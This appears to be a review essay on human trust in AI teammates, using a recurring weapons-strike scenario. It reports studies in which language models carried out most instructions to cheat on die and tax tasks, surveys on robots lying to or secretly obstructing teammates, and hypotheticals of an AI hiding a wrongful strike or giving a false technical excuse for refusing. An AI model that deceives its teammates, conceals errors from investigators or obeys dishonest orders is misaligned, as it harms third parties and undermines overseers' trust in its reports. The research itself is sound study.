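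Trivedi and colleagues briefly report preliminary results in which the moral violation had a significant effect on trust and people reacted differently to the two kinds of violation. This supports the idea that the reason for a loss matters as well as its size. But without the size of each effect, we can't tell how much more trust the selfish robot lost, or be sure that it lost more. Khavas and colleagues also cite a 2018 Naval Postgraduate School report in which Clark states more plainly that machines lose more trust through failures of integrity than through failures of competence.

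Players had to remember what each of three coloured shapes was worth and to whom. If some forgot that a pink triangle benefits the robot, they would have seen only a robot that lost points, and the measured difference between the conditions would be smaller than the true one. Trivedi and colleagues noticed this burden on memory and planned a three-dimensional version set in an office, with a fire extinguisher in place of the gold star, a fire for the red circle and a "life potion" for the pink triangle. These objects are easier to remember, but they have their own associations. Picking up a fire may look absurd or dangerous, while picking up a potion may look sensible, so the performance failure could seem worse for reasons unrelated to trust.

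The robot in this game also enriches itself at its own teammate's expense. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model, that is at least as much a lack of benevolence towards the truster as a lack of integrity. The AI that fires beside the house gains nothing for itself, and it harms strangers while helping its team. People who resent being robbed might be more tolerant of a machine that does wrong on their behalf. So the game is good evidence of how people respond to selfish machines, but weaker evidence of how they respond to machines that harm others while helping the team.

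### Allowances for an immature machine

How much trust an AI teammate loses after a moral failing may depend on whether colleagues think it could have known better. Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023), in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics, and looked for recurring themes. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a developing machine. They would feel responsible for what it did, and its unethical actions might not make them trust it less. Once they felt it had matured, the same actions probably would.

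This makes sense if trust depends on whom people blame. A father whose small child takes a toy from a shop thinks he has some teaching to do, not that the child is a thief. Similarly, a pilot who helped train a system may treat its first wrongful strike as a sign of a gap in its training. The pilot then sees the moral failing as a kind of mistake, and the difference between the two largely disappears.

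It is less clear how a pilot would know that an AI had matured. Children mature over years, in ways their parents can watch, whereas a software update can change what a system does overnight. Pilots would presumably judge partly by how well the AI flies, so improvements in skill would raise the moral standard they apply, and a very capable AI would lose more trust for a wrongful act than a less capable one. This resembles Landy and colleagues' finding that people welcome competence only in those who are moral. Judging maturity by flying skill could also mislead pilots, because a system may fly superbly and still be no better at judging when it is allowed to fire than it was a year before.

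The parental attitude is also risky while the machine is still immature. If an unethical act doesn't reduce trust, a pilot may give the system another chance in a setting where it is likely to repeat the act. A parent who excuses a child for playing with matches usually also keeps the child away from them, but a pilot might forgive an AI without restricting it in the same way.

To trust a mature teammate again, the pilots would want to understand how it had processed the situation, but they worried that they might not be able to. They would also expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve. This may help to explain why bare apologies and denials failed in the experiments by Schelble's group, since a teammate that offers only an apology or a denial doesn't tell its colleagues what will be different next time. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, a later study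 of human-robot collaboration, compares a wider set of responses to both moral and performance violations. The robot apologises, denies, explains, compensates or stays silent. The silent condition provides the comparison that the forty-team experiment lacked.

Lopez and colleagues point out that people in these interviews thought an immature machine can't bear moral responsibility, but an advanced one may be too complex for anyone to follow its decisions. If both are true, there may be no stage at which the pilot can hold the machine responsible and also understand what it did.

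Fourteen interviews can show a way of thinking but not how common it is, and the pilots were describing how they expected to react. Participants in the forty-team experiment trusted the unethical AI teammate less, so they did not make the same allowance for a new teammate. This may be partly because they had not helped train it and would not have felt responsible for it. They had also just met it, so they had not seen it improve in ways that might have offset what it did.

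### Cheating humans and cheating AIs

Another way to test whether people hold machines to a human standard is to compare how they judge a human and an AI that do the same thing. *Moral Behaviour Alters Impressions of Humans and Ais on Teams* (Shank, Dew and Sajjad, 2024) did this in four studies set in chess, esports and poetry writing. Participants read about a team of two humans and two AIs in which one member could cheat. The researchers varied whether this member was a human or an AI and whether it cheated. Participants then rated how good, powerful and active the member and the team seemed.

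Ethical behaviour increased perceived goodness more for the human than for the AI, and unethical behaviour increased perceived power more for the AI. The studies found no systematic difference in impressions of the team between cases where a human acted and cases where an AI did.

The result for ethical behaviour matters for the hypothesis that such behaviour is beneficial. These AIs showed the simplest form of restraint by passing up a chance to break the rules, and they got less credit for it than a human would. Perhaps people assume that a human who doesn't cheat has resisted a temptation, while an AI that doesn't cheat has only followed its programming. If so, an AI teammate will find it hard to earn moral trust through good conduct alone, particularly when nobody can see what it had to gain from behaving badly. If the AI guiding the weapons had held its fire beside the house, the officers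 might have thanked its designers or thought nothing of it.

The result for power is harder to interpret. A cheating AI may seem powerful because it has done something people thought it couldn't do, such as disregard the rules it was given. People can call an AI powerful without praising or trusting it. Someone might find a cheating chess program formidable and want it off the team for that reason. But power can also attract people who want to win, and the impression of strength may partly offset the damage to the AI's reputation. The ratings don't show which reaction is more likely, because participants judged a described team and did not have to decide whether to play on it.

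Shank and colleagues compare humans with AIs, and cheating with not cheating. They find that people judge the morality of AIs somewhat differently from that of humans. Because the studies don't compare cheating with losing through incompetence, they don't show whether a moral failing reduces trust in an AI more than a mistake does.

### A contrary finding about integrity

Kargarnovin and colleagues review evidence that appears to count against the importance of moral character. They report that signs of an agent's ability and benevolence predicted whether people complied with its requests and how well they performed, while signs of its integrity were weaker predictors. If that were right, people working with a machine would care mainly about what it can do and whether it helps them.

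The claim rests on *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates* by Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), which examines how an artificial agent might judge whether a person is trustworthy. The study concerned the ability, benevolence and integrity of its human participants, so the results can't show how people weigh these qualities in an AI.

The experiment is still useful because it gave people much the same incentive that Khavas and colleagues gave their robot. Fifty-four people spent ten minutes collecting products in a simulated supermarket for two simple agents, X and Z. Delivering a product earned 10 points for the player and 10 for the team. A player could also press "Collected" without having the product, which still earned the player 10 points but took 5 from the team. Giving up on a product lowered both scores by 5. One group imagined working in a temporary job that paid them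 by their personal score, which should have made lying attractive.

Almost nobody lied. The average honesty score was 1, the maximum, both in this group and in the group that received no special story. Centeio Jorge and colleagues conclude that their attempt to vary integrity failed. They suggest that players may have felt observed, since each was on a call with the experimenter, or that they may have had no real urge to lie in the game. Because nearly all the players were equally honest, their honesty couldn't predict much.

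Benevolence appeared to predict trustworthiness because the measures of the two overlapped. The researchers measured benevolence by favouritism, the share of a player's successful deliveries that went to agent X, and trustworthiness partly by the share of X's requests that the player fulfilled. Whenever a player chose to help Z, the game counted this as a rejection of X's current request. A player who makes 12 deliveries to X and 8 to Z and never fails has therefore fulfilled 12 of about 20 requests from X, or 60%, and the player's favouritism is also 60%. For any player who completes every task, the two measures are nearly equal. The reported correlation between them was 0.8, and Centeio Jorge and colleagues say that a high correlation is expected given the definitions.

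Ability did well for a similar reason. The number of products a player delivered to X in ten minutes had a correlation of 0.7 with the player's speed, because faster players get more done in a fixed time. Ability had no clear advantage when the outcome was the share of X's requests that the player fulfilled, which had a correlation of 0.2 with speed and 0.3 with honesty, both with wide uncertainty. So this experiment does not support the view that integrity is unimportant, even in people.

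Kargarnovin and colleagues cite other research in which people were more receptive to AI teammates that seemed competent and warm, and competence generally mattered more than warmth. Goodwin's work shows that warmth and morality are different, so this finding doesn't necessarily add to the evidence against the importance of character. An AI's pleasant manner is a poor guide to whether it would endanger a bystander.

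The experiment on feelings therefore remains the better evidence against assuming that the human pattern applies to AI teammates, since failures of ability provoked the stronger negative reaction. The search game suggests the opposite, or at least that moral failings have a distinct effect. Both results could be right, because a robot's mistake may irritate people more at the time, while its selfishness may do more to change what they expect of it.

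### Saying and relying

"Trust" can mean what people say about a teammate or how much they rely on it. Researchers usually measure stated trust with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the AI's score, following its advice or giving it a task. Khavas and colleagues note that behavioural measures can track trust more closely in time than questionnaires do, but are highly prone to error. Collecting both is one of the search game's main strengths, because a player may rate the selfish robot as dishonest and still accept its score.

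Kargarnovin and colleagues' review counts a study as being about trust if it measures trust directly or uses reliance or compliance as a substitute. That is reasonable for sorting a large literature, but two "trust" studies may then have different results only because one measured people's opinions and the other measured their behavior.

Several signs suggest that people's opinion of a teammate can differ from how they treat it. In the supermarket experiment, one group imagined that agent X was a friend and colleague. On questions about whether they had looked out for X, they scored about one point higher on a seven-point scale than the group without this story, but they gave X about the same share of their deliveries. Centeio Jorge and colleagues think the story may have changed how people felt about X without much changing how they helped it. This study was also small, and the difference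 in feeling was uncertain, but it compared feeling and behaviour directly.

Trust and reliance can also diverge when people think less of an AI. Kargarnovin and colleagues report that people under time pressure may rely on an AI's suggestions even while judging it to be less useful, so reliance can exceed trust when there is no time to do anything else. They also describe a study in which an AI made work easier and faster, but people sometimes preferred to do it by hand. Reliance can therefore fall short of what the AI's performance warrants when people value control. Neither case involves ethics, so how much people use an AI does not by itself show whether they morally approve or disapprove of it.

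The most relevant evidence on moral failings is in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*. People in its scenario study apparently judged some wrongs more harshly than others, but withdrew trust for both the worse and the milder ones. Its focus groups were still willing to trust an unethical AI with tasks. People often treat a skilled colleague with poor morals in a similar way, letting him do the work he is good at but not trusting him with money.

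However, people in the focus groups only said how they would rely on the AI in future; they were not observed making a choice. Players in the search game made a real choice, but a crude one, because they had to accept or discard everything the robot found in a round. An officer has more options and might let the AI guide the weapons on an open road, where there is nobody to harm, but switch it off near houses. Her overall use of the system would fall only slightly, so a researcher who counted missions might conclude that the AI's conduct had barely reduced her trust in it.

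An experiment could distinguish doubts about an AI's competence from doubts about its character by letting people choose which tasks to hand over. If they doubt its competence, they should keep the difficult tasks, whether or not a wrongful shortcut is available. If they doubt its character, they should keep the tasks in which it could gain by doing harm, even when they are easy.

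## Do people want an AI teammate that breaks rules for the team's benefit?

People often accept the benefit when a machine does wrong on their behalf, and they tend to pick a dishonest agent when they can choose between agents. But many would rather not delegate the task at all, and people disagree about whether a robot may lie to a teammate for the sake of the result. Most of this evidence concerns machines that do wrong or help people do it. One set of experiments also measures how often human and machine agents refuse dishonest orders, but not how the people who gave the orders react.

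The two officers lose nothing when an AI fires beside the house, unlike people whose robot teammate takes points from their own team. Any objection the officers have must therefore come from conscience, fear of blame, or worry about what the system will do next.

### When a machine's bad decision pays

*Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports online experiments on two ways of dividing a decision between a person and a machine. In one, the person decides and the machine serves as a corrective. In the other, the roles are reversed, which is what people usually mean by a "human in the loop". Many proposals for controlling AI depend on this second arrangement.

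People who were supposed to correct the machine's bad decisions took advantage of them instead. When people made the decisions, they chose in much the same way whether a machine or another human was there to correct them. Krügel and colleagues cautiously favour having the human decide and the machine correct.

The case for that arrangement is mostly that the other one fails. If people make similar decisions whether a machine or a human is there to correct them, the machine is no worse in that role, but neither necessarily makes people more honest. An ethical machine could still block a wrong after someone has chosen it, if its designers gave it suitable standards and the power to overrule that choice.

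Part of the result may have little to do with machines, because people generally find it easier to allow a wrong than to start one. Suppose the weapons system selects the vehicle beside the house and will fire in ten seconds unless an officer cancels. She can let the time run out without ever having proposed the strike. If the commander has to order it himself, he must first put the wrong into words. The family is in the same danger either way, but letting the system fire is much easier on anyone's conscience than ordering the strike.

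### Telling a machine to cheat

How explicit people have to be matters a great deal. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so reporting honestly earned 35 cents and always reporting a six earned 60.

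Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a simple machine agent through one of three interfaces:

- With rules, they specified what the machine should report for each possible roll.
- With training data, they chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes.
- With a goal, they set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

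Participants in the machine groups had to delegate in the first study (597 participants) but could choose whether to delegate in the second (801 participants). The shares of participants who were honest were almost the same in both studies.

| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine rules | 75% |
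| Chose training data | 50% |
| Set a goal | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral cost of cheating, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can ask for the money without saying how the machine should get it, while someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has spelled out a lie. The fall from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers because writing rules leaves no such vagueness, but perhaps people find it a little easier to write a lie for a machine to tell than to tell it themselves.

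The lowest figure may overstate how many people meant to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person choosing at random would count as honest only 14% of the time. With money at stake, it is unlikely that nearly everyone chose at random, but some people who picked a middle setting may have wanted a sensible balance and never thought of it as lying. The researchers found the same pattern in the size of the reported rolls, though a careless setting would inflate that too. The dial therefore shows that a vague goal produces much more dishonesty than explicit rules, but not how much of it people intended.

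The result applies easily to teams. If a commander gives an AI teammate only a goal, such as "clear the road by dark, whatever it takes," he can later say that he never told it to fire beside a house. He has this excuse because the AI is free to choose its own methods, and that freedom is part of what makes it a teammate.

### Human agents refuse more often

With large language models, people can give a machine the same written instructions they would give a person. In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for both human and machine agents in the die task. Participants classified about a quarter of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, while independent raters put the share at 40%. The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

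Human and AI agents responded very differently to instructions to cheat. A further 975 people acted as the human agents, with a financial incentive to follow their instructions. Nearly all agents of both kinds followed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, and many reported honestly at their own expense. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. The AI agents also complied with instructions written for humans, so differences in wording don't explain the gap.

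A fourth study used tax evasion, which is closer to the case of the house because someone outside the team loses. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of what they declared to the Red Cross. If E is what a person earned and D what they declared, they kept

E − 0.35D

and the charity received 0.35D. Every dollar hidden therefore moved 35 cents from the Red Cross to the participant. This did not put people off using machines for the purpose. They intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of income on average and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. It amounts to less than one cent of lost donation for each dollar earned.

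How the agents responded to the instructions mattered more. Across the two tasks, humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, while machines carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. An employer who replaces a human assistant with an obedient machine may get two or three times as much cheating from staff whose intentions haven't changed.

Warnings to the models reduced compliance, but general ones, such as a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, had little effect except on GPT-4, the oldest of the four models. The most effective warning was a ban on misreporting die rolls under any circumstances, which the researchers added to the end of the user's request. Few organisations could write such a specific ban for every possible wrong. All four models are also old by the standards of 2026, so their compliance rates are a poor guide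 to newer systems, though the evidence about people's requests should stay relevant for longer.

These agents refused instructions that people had actually written. But those people did not go on to work with the agents that refused them, so the experiments can't show whether they would have respected such an agent, argued with it or replaced it.

### Guilt, blame and the risk of being next

A simple inequality helps to show what the experiments leave out. Suppose a person will let an agent cheat for them if

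g > m + b + r

where g is the gain, m is the moral discomfort, b is the blame they expect if it comes out, and r is the expected loss if the agent later cheats them too. In the die task, g was at most 25 cents, nobody faced a penalty, and the agent had no way of turning on its user. Moral discomfort was nearly all that held people back, which is why the interface could have such a large effect.

The evidence doesn't really support the idea that a machine lowers m just by being a machine. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) used a modified dictator game, in which two decision makers jointly choose how to divide money with someone who has no say. Some people shared the decision with another human and others with a machine. The two groups' feelings of responsibility and guilt did not differ detectably, and any effect on their choices was small and statistically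 insignificant.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, found a bigger effect when they changed how much each person's choices counted. People's decisions were used to train an algorithm that would make moral choices, and the share of selfish decisions rose when each person had less influence on the result. Together with the die task, this suggests that people feel less guilt when their part in a wrong is vague or small, and that a machine affects guilt mainly by making their part vaguer or smaller. An AI trained on the decisions of thousands of officers could become willing to fire near houses without any of those officers feeling responsible.

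People may also receive less blame when they delegate to an AI. In the *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) experiment, observers tended to judge people more leniently after a bad outcome if they had delegated the task to an artificial agent rather than a human. The delegators did not exploit this leniency, but they may not have foreseen it. People who learn that they will be blamed less if they delegate to a machine might behave worse.

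Real teams probably differ most from these experiments in the last term, r. If an AI hides a wrongful strike from the army's investigators, the officers may wonder whether it would also hide a fault in its own sensors. An employee favoured by a dishonest manager has much the same worry. This gives even selfish people a reason to want an honest teammate. But the gain from dishonesty can also be far more than 25 cents, since a mission or a career may be at stake. It is therefore unclear whether people in real teams are more or less tempted than people rolling dice.

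### Lies told to a teammate

Sometimes an AI could help the team by misleading one of its members. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people recruited online to imagine a two-member team searching a building for victims after an earthquake. They described three ways in which one searcher could mislead the other:

- The searcher falsely reports that an area is already clear, so that the teammate goes to search elsewhere.
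- The teammate asks why the searcher is taking a roundabout route. Rubble in several places is the true reason, but the searcher falsely says that one particular door is blocked, because this is quicker to explain.
- The searcher has no key to a door and secretly blocks the teammate's path, so that the teammate has to open that door and take a longer route.

Participants rated on a five-point scale whether misleading a teammate was fine, given that it helped the team. In the first group (49 people), the participant misled a human teammate. In the second (50 people), a robot misled its human teammate. In the third (48 people), the participant misled a robot. Only the second group's ratings bear directly on whether people would accept an AI teammate that lies.

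Opinion on the false report split into two camps, for and against, with no significant difference between the three groups. Over all the questions, people judged a robot that misled a human almost exactly as they judged a human who did so. Average approval was about 10 percentage points higher when the victim was a robot. About 60% approved of giving a robot the false explanation, and about 60% of blocking its path.

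With groups this small, a 10-point gap on a single question could easily be due to chance. Pooling the questions helps, but less than if different people had answered each one. Some participants may also have been unsure what they were approving. As printed in the paper, the question about the blocked path is whether it is fine "to provide this untrue information", but the searcher in that scenario says nothing.

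The strongest support was for an explanation that was accurate, and so not a lie, but did not reflect how the searcher had actually planned the route. With a human teammate, more than half of participants approved and 15% objected. Support was about 10 points higher when a robot gave the explanation to a human. People may therefore accept an AI simplifying its reasons without wanting it to invent them.

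Support for the false explanation and the blocked path fell when participants learned that the teammate would probably find out. A team that reviews its missions will eventually find out. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare robots with doctors, who have long debated when they may deceive patients. They recall a warning that placebos work only while patients trust the doctor, and that this trust wears away once people know that doctors use placebos.

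The same could happen to a false "all clear". Suppose the lie saves five minutes per mission until the officer discovers it and starts spending one minute checking each of the twenty rooms the AI reports as clear. Every later mission then takes twenty minutes longer, which cancels the time saved by four lies. The lie also endangers anyone trapped in the unsearched area if the AI is held up before it gets there. The survey didn't ask participants to weigh either risk, so they were approving of a lie that works as planned.

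The greater willingness to mislead a robot fits a wider pattern. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments in which people played economic games with a human or an AI partner. People expected the AI to cooperate, but they were less inclined to cooperate in return than they were with a human. Colleagues may therefore trust an AI teammate that always behaves well and still treat it worse than a human who behaves the same way.

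### Why colleagues may resent an upright AI

People can also dislike an honest colleague because of what the honesty implies about them. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez studied this among humans in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008). In one experiment, people who had gone along with a racist task disliked someone who refused on principle to do it, but people who had only watched did not. In another, people who had given a speech against their own beliefs disliked someone who had declined to give one, while uninvolved observers preferred the person who declined.

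Those who complied disliked the rebel because they expected the rebel to look down on them for complying. The effect disappeared when participants first wrote about a trait or value that was important to them, presumably because this made them feel more secure about their own worth.

Minson and Monin's *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012) found something similar even though nobody had refused to do anything. Meat eaters were asked for words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% gave negative ones. Those who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior gave more negative words. In a second study, participants rated vegetarians less favourably if they had first imagined how vegetarians would judge them. So people can resent a well-behaved minority even if it hasn't criticised them.

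If this applies to AI, the officers' reaction would depend on what they had already done. A commander who ordered strikes near houses last week may take the AI's refusal this week as an accusation, while a colonel who reads about it later thinks the system behaved well. Studies in which people only read about an AI teammate put them in the colonel's position. Such studies could therefore overestimate how much people would welcome an ethical AI that calls their own conduct into question.

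People may also resent a machine less than a human rebel. A rebel's reproach hurts only if the rebel seems to have a low opinion of others, and people may not believe that an AI has opinions of them. A commander can dismiss a rule in a machine more easily than a colleague's contempt, but he may still resent the system for other reasons, such as the delay or the record it leaves of his order.

Neither of these papers studied AI. Extending them to AI would take an experiment in which some people do something questionable and then meet an AI or a human that refuses to do it, while another group only watches. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) describes an experiment with 217 students in which some groups worked with a supportive AI and others with a sceptical, contrarian one. That experiment can show how groups respond to an AI that questions their reasoning, possibly even when their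 reasoning is decent, but it doesn't test how they respond to a moral rebel, who objects to something people have done.

### Distrusting the machine and taking the money

People report trusting an AI teammate less when it does wrong, so their stated preferences seem to favor an ethical one. Their revealed preferences, which researchers infer from their choices, seem to favor one less strongly.

The clearest case is an additional study by Köbis and colleagues in which people chose an agent for the die task after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. Participants could get dishonest reports without telling an agent to cheat, by choosing one that had already misreported rolls.

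People have shown this preference with human agents too. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose human agents to make donations for them, and tended to choose those who would give least. It also cites work by Cohn and colleagues, who found that people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a human, and that dishonest people preferred to deal with machines. If staff can choose their own AI teammates, those who most need restraining may therefore choose the most permissive systems. However, the paper's own experiment found that delegation can also encourage people to act for the common good, in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

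However, people who pick the most dishonest agent available may still prefer to have no agent at all. When Köbis and colleagues let participants decide whether to delegate, about half did so under every interface. The researchers had expected more people to delegate with the vaguer interfaces, which made it easier to cheat without admitting it, but this did not happen. In both studies with language models, 74% of participants said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves in future. Honest participants felt this most strongly, but most of those who had cheated also preferred to do it themselves.

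Both the choices and the stated answers are limited evidence of what people want. The choices involved a few cents in a single session, and in the die task only the research budget lost money. A person who takes 25 cents from researchers through a machine may still refuse a promotion that depends on a stranger's death. People who say they distrust a cheating AI, meanwhile, have usually not had to give up anything to avoid one.

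People can sincerely distrust a teammate and still willingly take the money it has won, because taking the money doesn't require them to trust what it will do next. An officer may dislike the weapons system because she believes it would endanger anyone in its way, and still accept the commendation for clearing the road before dark. Her distrust alone would do little to protect the next family. Their safety would depend on whether she is willing to give up the system's results, or whether someone outside the team who gains nothing from them can stop it from firing.

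## How does the manner of a refusal change what it costs the team?

A tactful refusal can spare a colleague embarrassment, shorten the argument and make people more willing to rely on the AI afterwards, but the team still has to go without the action the AI declines to take. Unlike most of the team experiments, the studies of wording test refusal directly, and one also covers lying. However, they mostly record people's opinions of teammates in videos or written scenarios, so they offer little evidence on how well teams perform.

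### The parts of the cost

Suppose the commander orders a strike on the vehicle beside the house and the AI declines. The cost to the team has four parts:

C = (V − W) + T + F + R

V is the value of the strike and W is the value of whatever the team does instead, so V − W is what the team loses by not striking. T is the value of the time the team spends arguing or finding another way. F is the commander's loss of face, meaning damage to the image of himself that he wants others to accept. R is what the team loses later if the officers rely on the AI less. In Steiner's equation, V − W lowers the team's potential, while T, F and R are process losses.

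Wording affects these parts differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose the strike is worth 10 points, blocking the road is worth 8, and each minute takes away half a point. A flat refusal leads to six minutes of argument, and the officers then double-check the AI on each of the next ten missions, which loses half a point each time. If the AI gives a clear reason, the argument takes two minutes and the later checking loses only a tenth of a point per mission. Blocking the road takes four more minutes.

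| Part of the cost | Flat refusal | Refusal with a reason | Reason plus roadblock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost action | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Time | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Lower reliance | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total, leaving out loss of face | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The reason saves six points, and the roadblock saves another six. However the AI words its refusal, the 10 points for the lost strike can be reduced only if somebody carries out another plan. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which presents a scheme for classifying refusals by language models, draws a similar distinction between an "alternative offer", where the model only proposes other help, and an "executed alternative", where the reply itself contains that help. An AI that gives the commander a worked-out plan for the roadblock has done more for the team than one that says it would be glad to discuss other options.

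Loss of face has no obvious value in points, and a team score would normally leave it out, but it affects whether people want to keep working together. If the army's score deducts 50 points for injuring the family, V is negative and the refusal saves the team points, no matter how rudely the AI refuses.

The wording of a refusal can only partly reduce the loss of reliance. Giving a reason helps the officers predict when the AI will decline again, so they can keep using it on the open road and plan differently near houses. In Webb and colleagues' firefighting game, the explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but players who received it regained more trust afterward. However, an officer who knows the AI won't strike near houses has good reason to rely on it less there, and the wording shouldn't persuade her otherwise.

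### What to check before accepting an order

A machine can give a useful reason only if it has some record of why it is declining. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, proposed five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an order:

- **Knowledge.** Does it know how to do the task? A weapons system with no procedure for disabling a bridge fails here.
- **Capacity.** Is it physically able to do the task, both normally and at the moment? It may know how to fire but have a jammed mechanism.
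- **Goal priority and timing.** Can it do the task right now? It may already be covering the other officer.
- **Social role and obligation.** Does its role oblige it to do this for this person? A passing stranger has no standing to order a strike.
- **Normative permissibility.** Would the task break a moral principle or some other norm? This is where the family in the house comes in.

Briggs and Scheutz put the conditions on role and permissibility into a logical rule:

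obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

A robot adopts an action as a goal if it has an obligation to do it and no principle permits the robot to leave it undone. The demonstration used only one such principle, which permits a robot to decline anything that might harm someone, including itself.

In the demonstration, a person told a small robot standing at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot refused, saying there was "no support ahead". The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked. By giving its reason, the robot shortened the argument, because the person knew what would have to change. If it had said only "Sorry, I cannot do that", the person would have had to guess.

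But the robot accepted the promise without checking it. A commander who wants the strike could tell the AI that the house is empty, and if the AI accepts any such assurance, anyone can talk it out of refusing. Briggs and Scheutz offered the dialogue as a proof of concept and did not measure how people reacted to it. They also wrote the robot's explanations by hand for particular cases.

In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) make the wider case for machines that can refuse. They point out that people rarely give each other perfect instructions, and that saying no is often how they discover a misunderstanding. In their example, a contractor asks a robot for one more plank for the floor, and the robot rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The contractor never wanted that, and if the robot had objected, he would have lost a few seconds and avoided a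 quarrel. In such a case V is negative even for the person who gave the order, so a refusal in almost any wording does the team little harm.

### A reply can be too harsh or too mild

Loss of face is the part of the cost that depends most directly on wording. In the politeness theory these researchers use, people want others to approve of them and their wishes (positive face), and they want to act without interference (negative face). A moral refusal threatens a commander's positive face because it expresses disapproval of what he wanted. It may also threaten his negative face by getting in his way.

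Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, proposed that a refusal's threat to face should be proportional to how wrong the request is. They tested this with 58 people, who watched videos of a robot teaching two students the board game Battleship. When one student left to take a phone call, the other made an improper request, either minor (a hint about how to win) or grave (to check the absent student's wallet for money). The robot replied with either a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or a rebuke telling the student that asking was wrong. Everyone saw all four combinations, in different orders, and rated the robot after each.

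The clearest result was that rebuking the student for the minor request was too harsh. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, was almost 89,000. A rebuke for the minor request was also the only combination of response and request that clearly made the robot less likeable than it had been before any request, with a Bayes factor of 96.

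The evidence that a reply can be too mild is much weaker. The Bayes factor for the question being too mild a response to the wallet request was only 2.7, and the robot didn't become noticeably less likeable. People rated the robot as too polite, at 67 on a scale where 50 was ideal, but they had already put it at 60 after the introductory video. Jackson and colleagues conclude that designers who are unsure should err on the side of mildness. That is sensible if the aim is to be liked, but less clearly right for grave requests, where Jackson and colleagues worry that an overly polite robot may seem to approve.

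The mild reply may have had a different fault. Because it was a question, a student who answered "yes, I'm sure" might still have expected the robot to open the wallet. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* would probably class this as an implicit refusal, because the listener has to infer it. A reply such as "I won't look in her wallet" would be clear about the act without scolding the person, but the experiment didn't include one, so it can't separate the effect of a reply's gentleness from that of its clarity. *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) compares a wider range of politeness strategies and also starts from the premise that people expect a robot's response to be proportionate.

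The participants were also bystanders to the refusal. In research on human moral rebels, observers liked a person who refused to do something questionable, but people who had already gone along with it resented that person. The student who asked about the wallet might have disliked both of the robot's replies, and the rebuke much more. The study also had no condition in which the robot obeyed, so it shows which refusal people prefer but not how much less they like a robot for refusing.

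Briggs and colleagues say that a reply should depend on the gravity of the request, whether the person knew it was wrong, how certain the robot is, and the robot's standing in the group. They also distinguish blaming the act from blaming the person who requested it. If the commander doesn't know about the family, the AI needs only to tell him, and a rebuke would be unfair as well as rude. If he does know, saying "I won't fire while people are in the house" makes it easier for him to back down than attacking his character would.

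An AI teammate that is unsure about a request can ask a question, but asking carries its own risk. Briggs and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a robot that asks for clarification about an improper request, when it could decline, can have a bad influence on the person who made the request and on bystanders. Presumably the question implies that the robot would comply once it had the details. An AI that asks "Which side of the house?" before a strike sounds ready to fire, whereas one that asks "Is anyone in the house?" is checking whether the strike is permissible.

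### True reasons and convenient ones

Jackson and colleagues advise that robots give the moral reason for a refusal even when a practical reason is also true, because a robot that mentions only its inability seems to condone the request. Blaming the equipment is the easiest way for an AI to save a commander's face. If it says that its camera has lost the target, nobody has to discuss whether the order was wrong. But the AI then seems to condone the order, and if the camera still has the target, the AI is also lying to its teammate.

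The best evidence on the difference between disobeying orders and lying comes from *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, a scenario experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Explanations raised trust in an AI that had disobeyed orders but lowered trust in one that had lied.

The two explanations plausibly affect people's beliefs in different ways. Colleagues can already see that an AI has disobeyed, but they may blame a fault or stubbornness until an explanation gives them a better interpretation. After a lie, they may at first assume the AI made an honest mistake, until the explanation confirms that it misled them on purpose. If so, the AI that blames its camera takes a bad risk to avoid a moment of awkwardness, because explaining itself will make matters worse if the officers read the mission log and ask.

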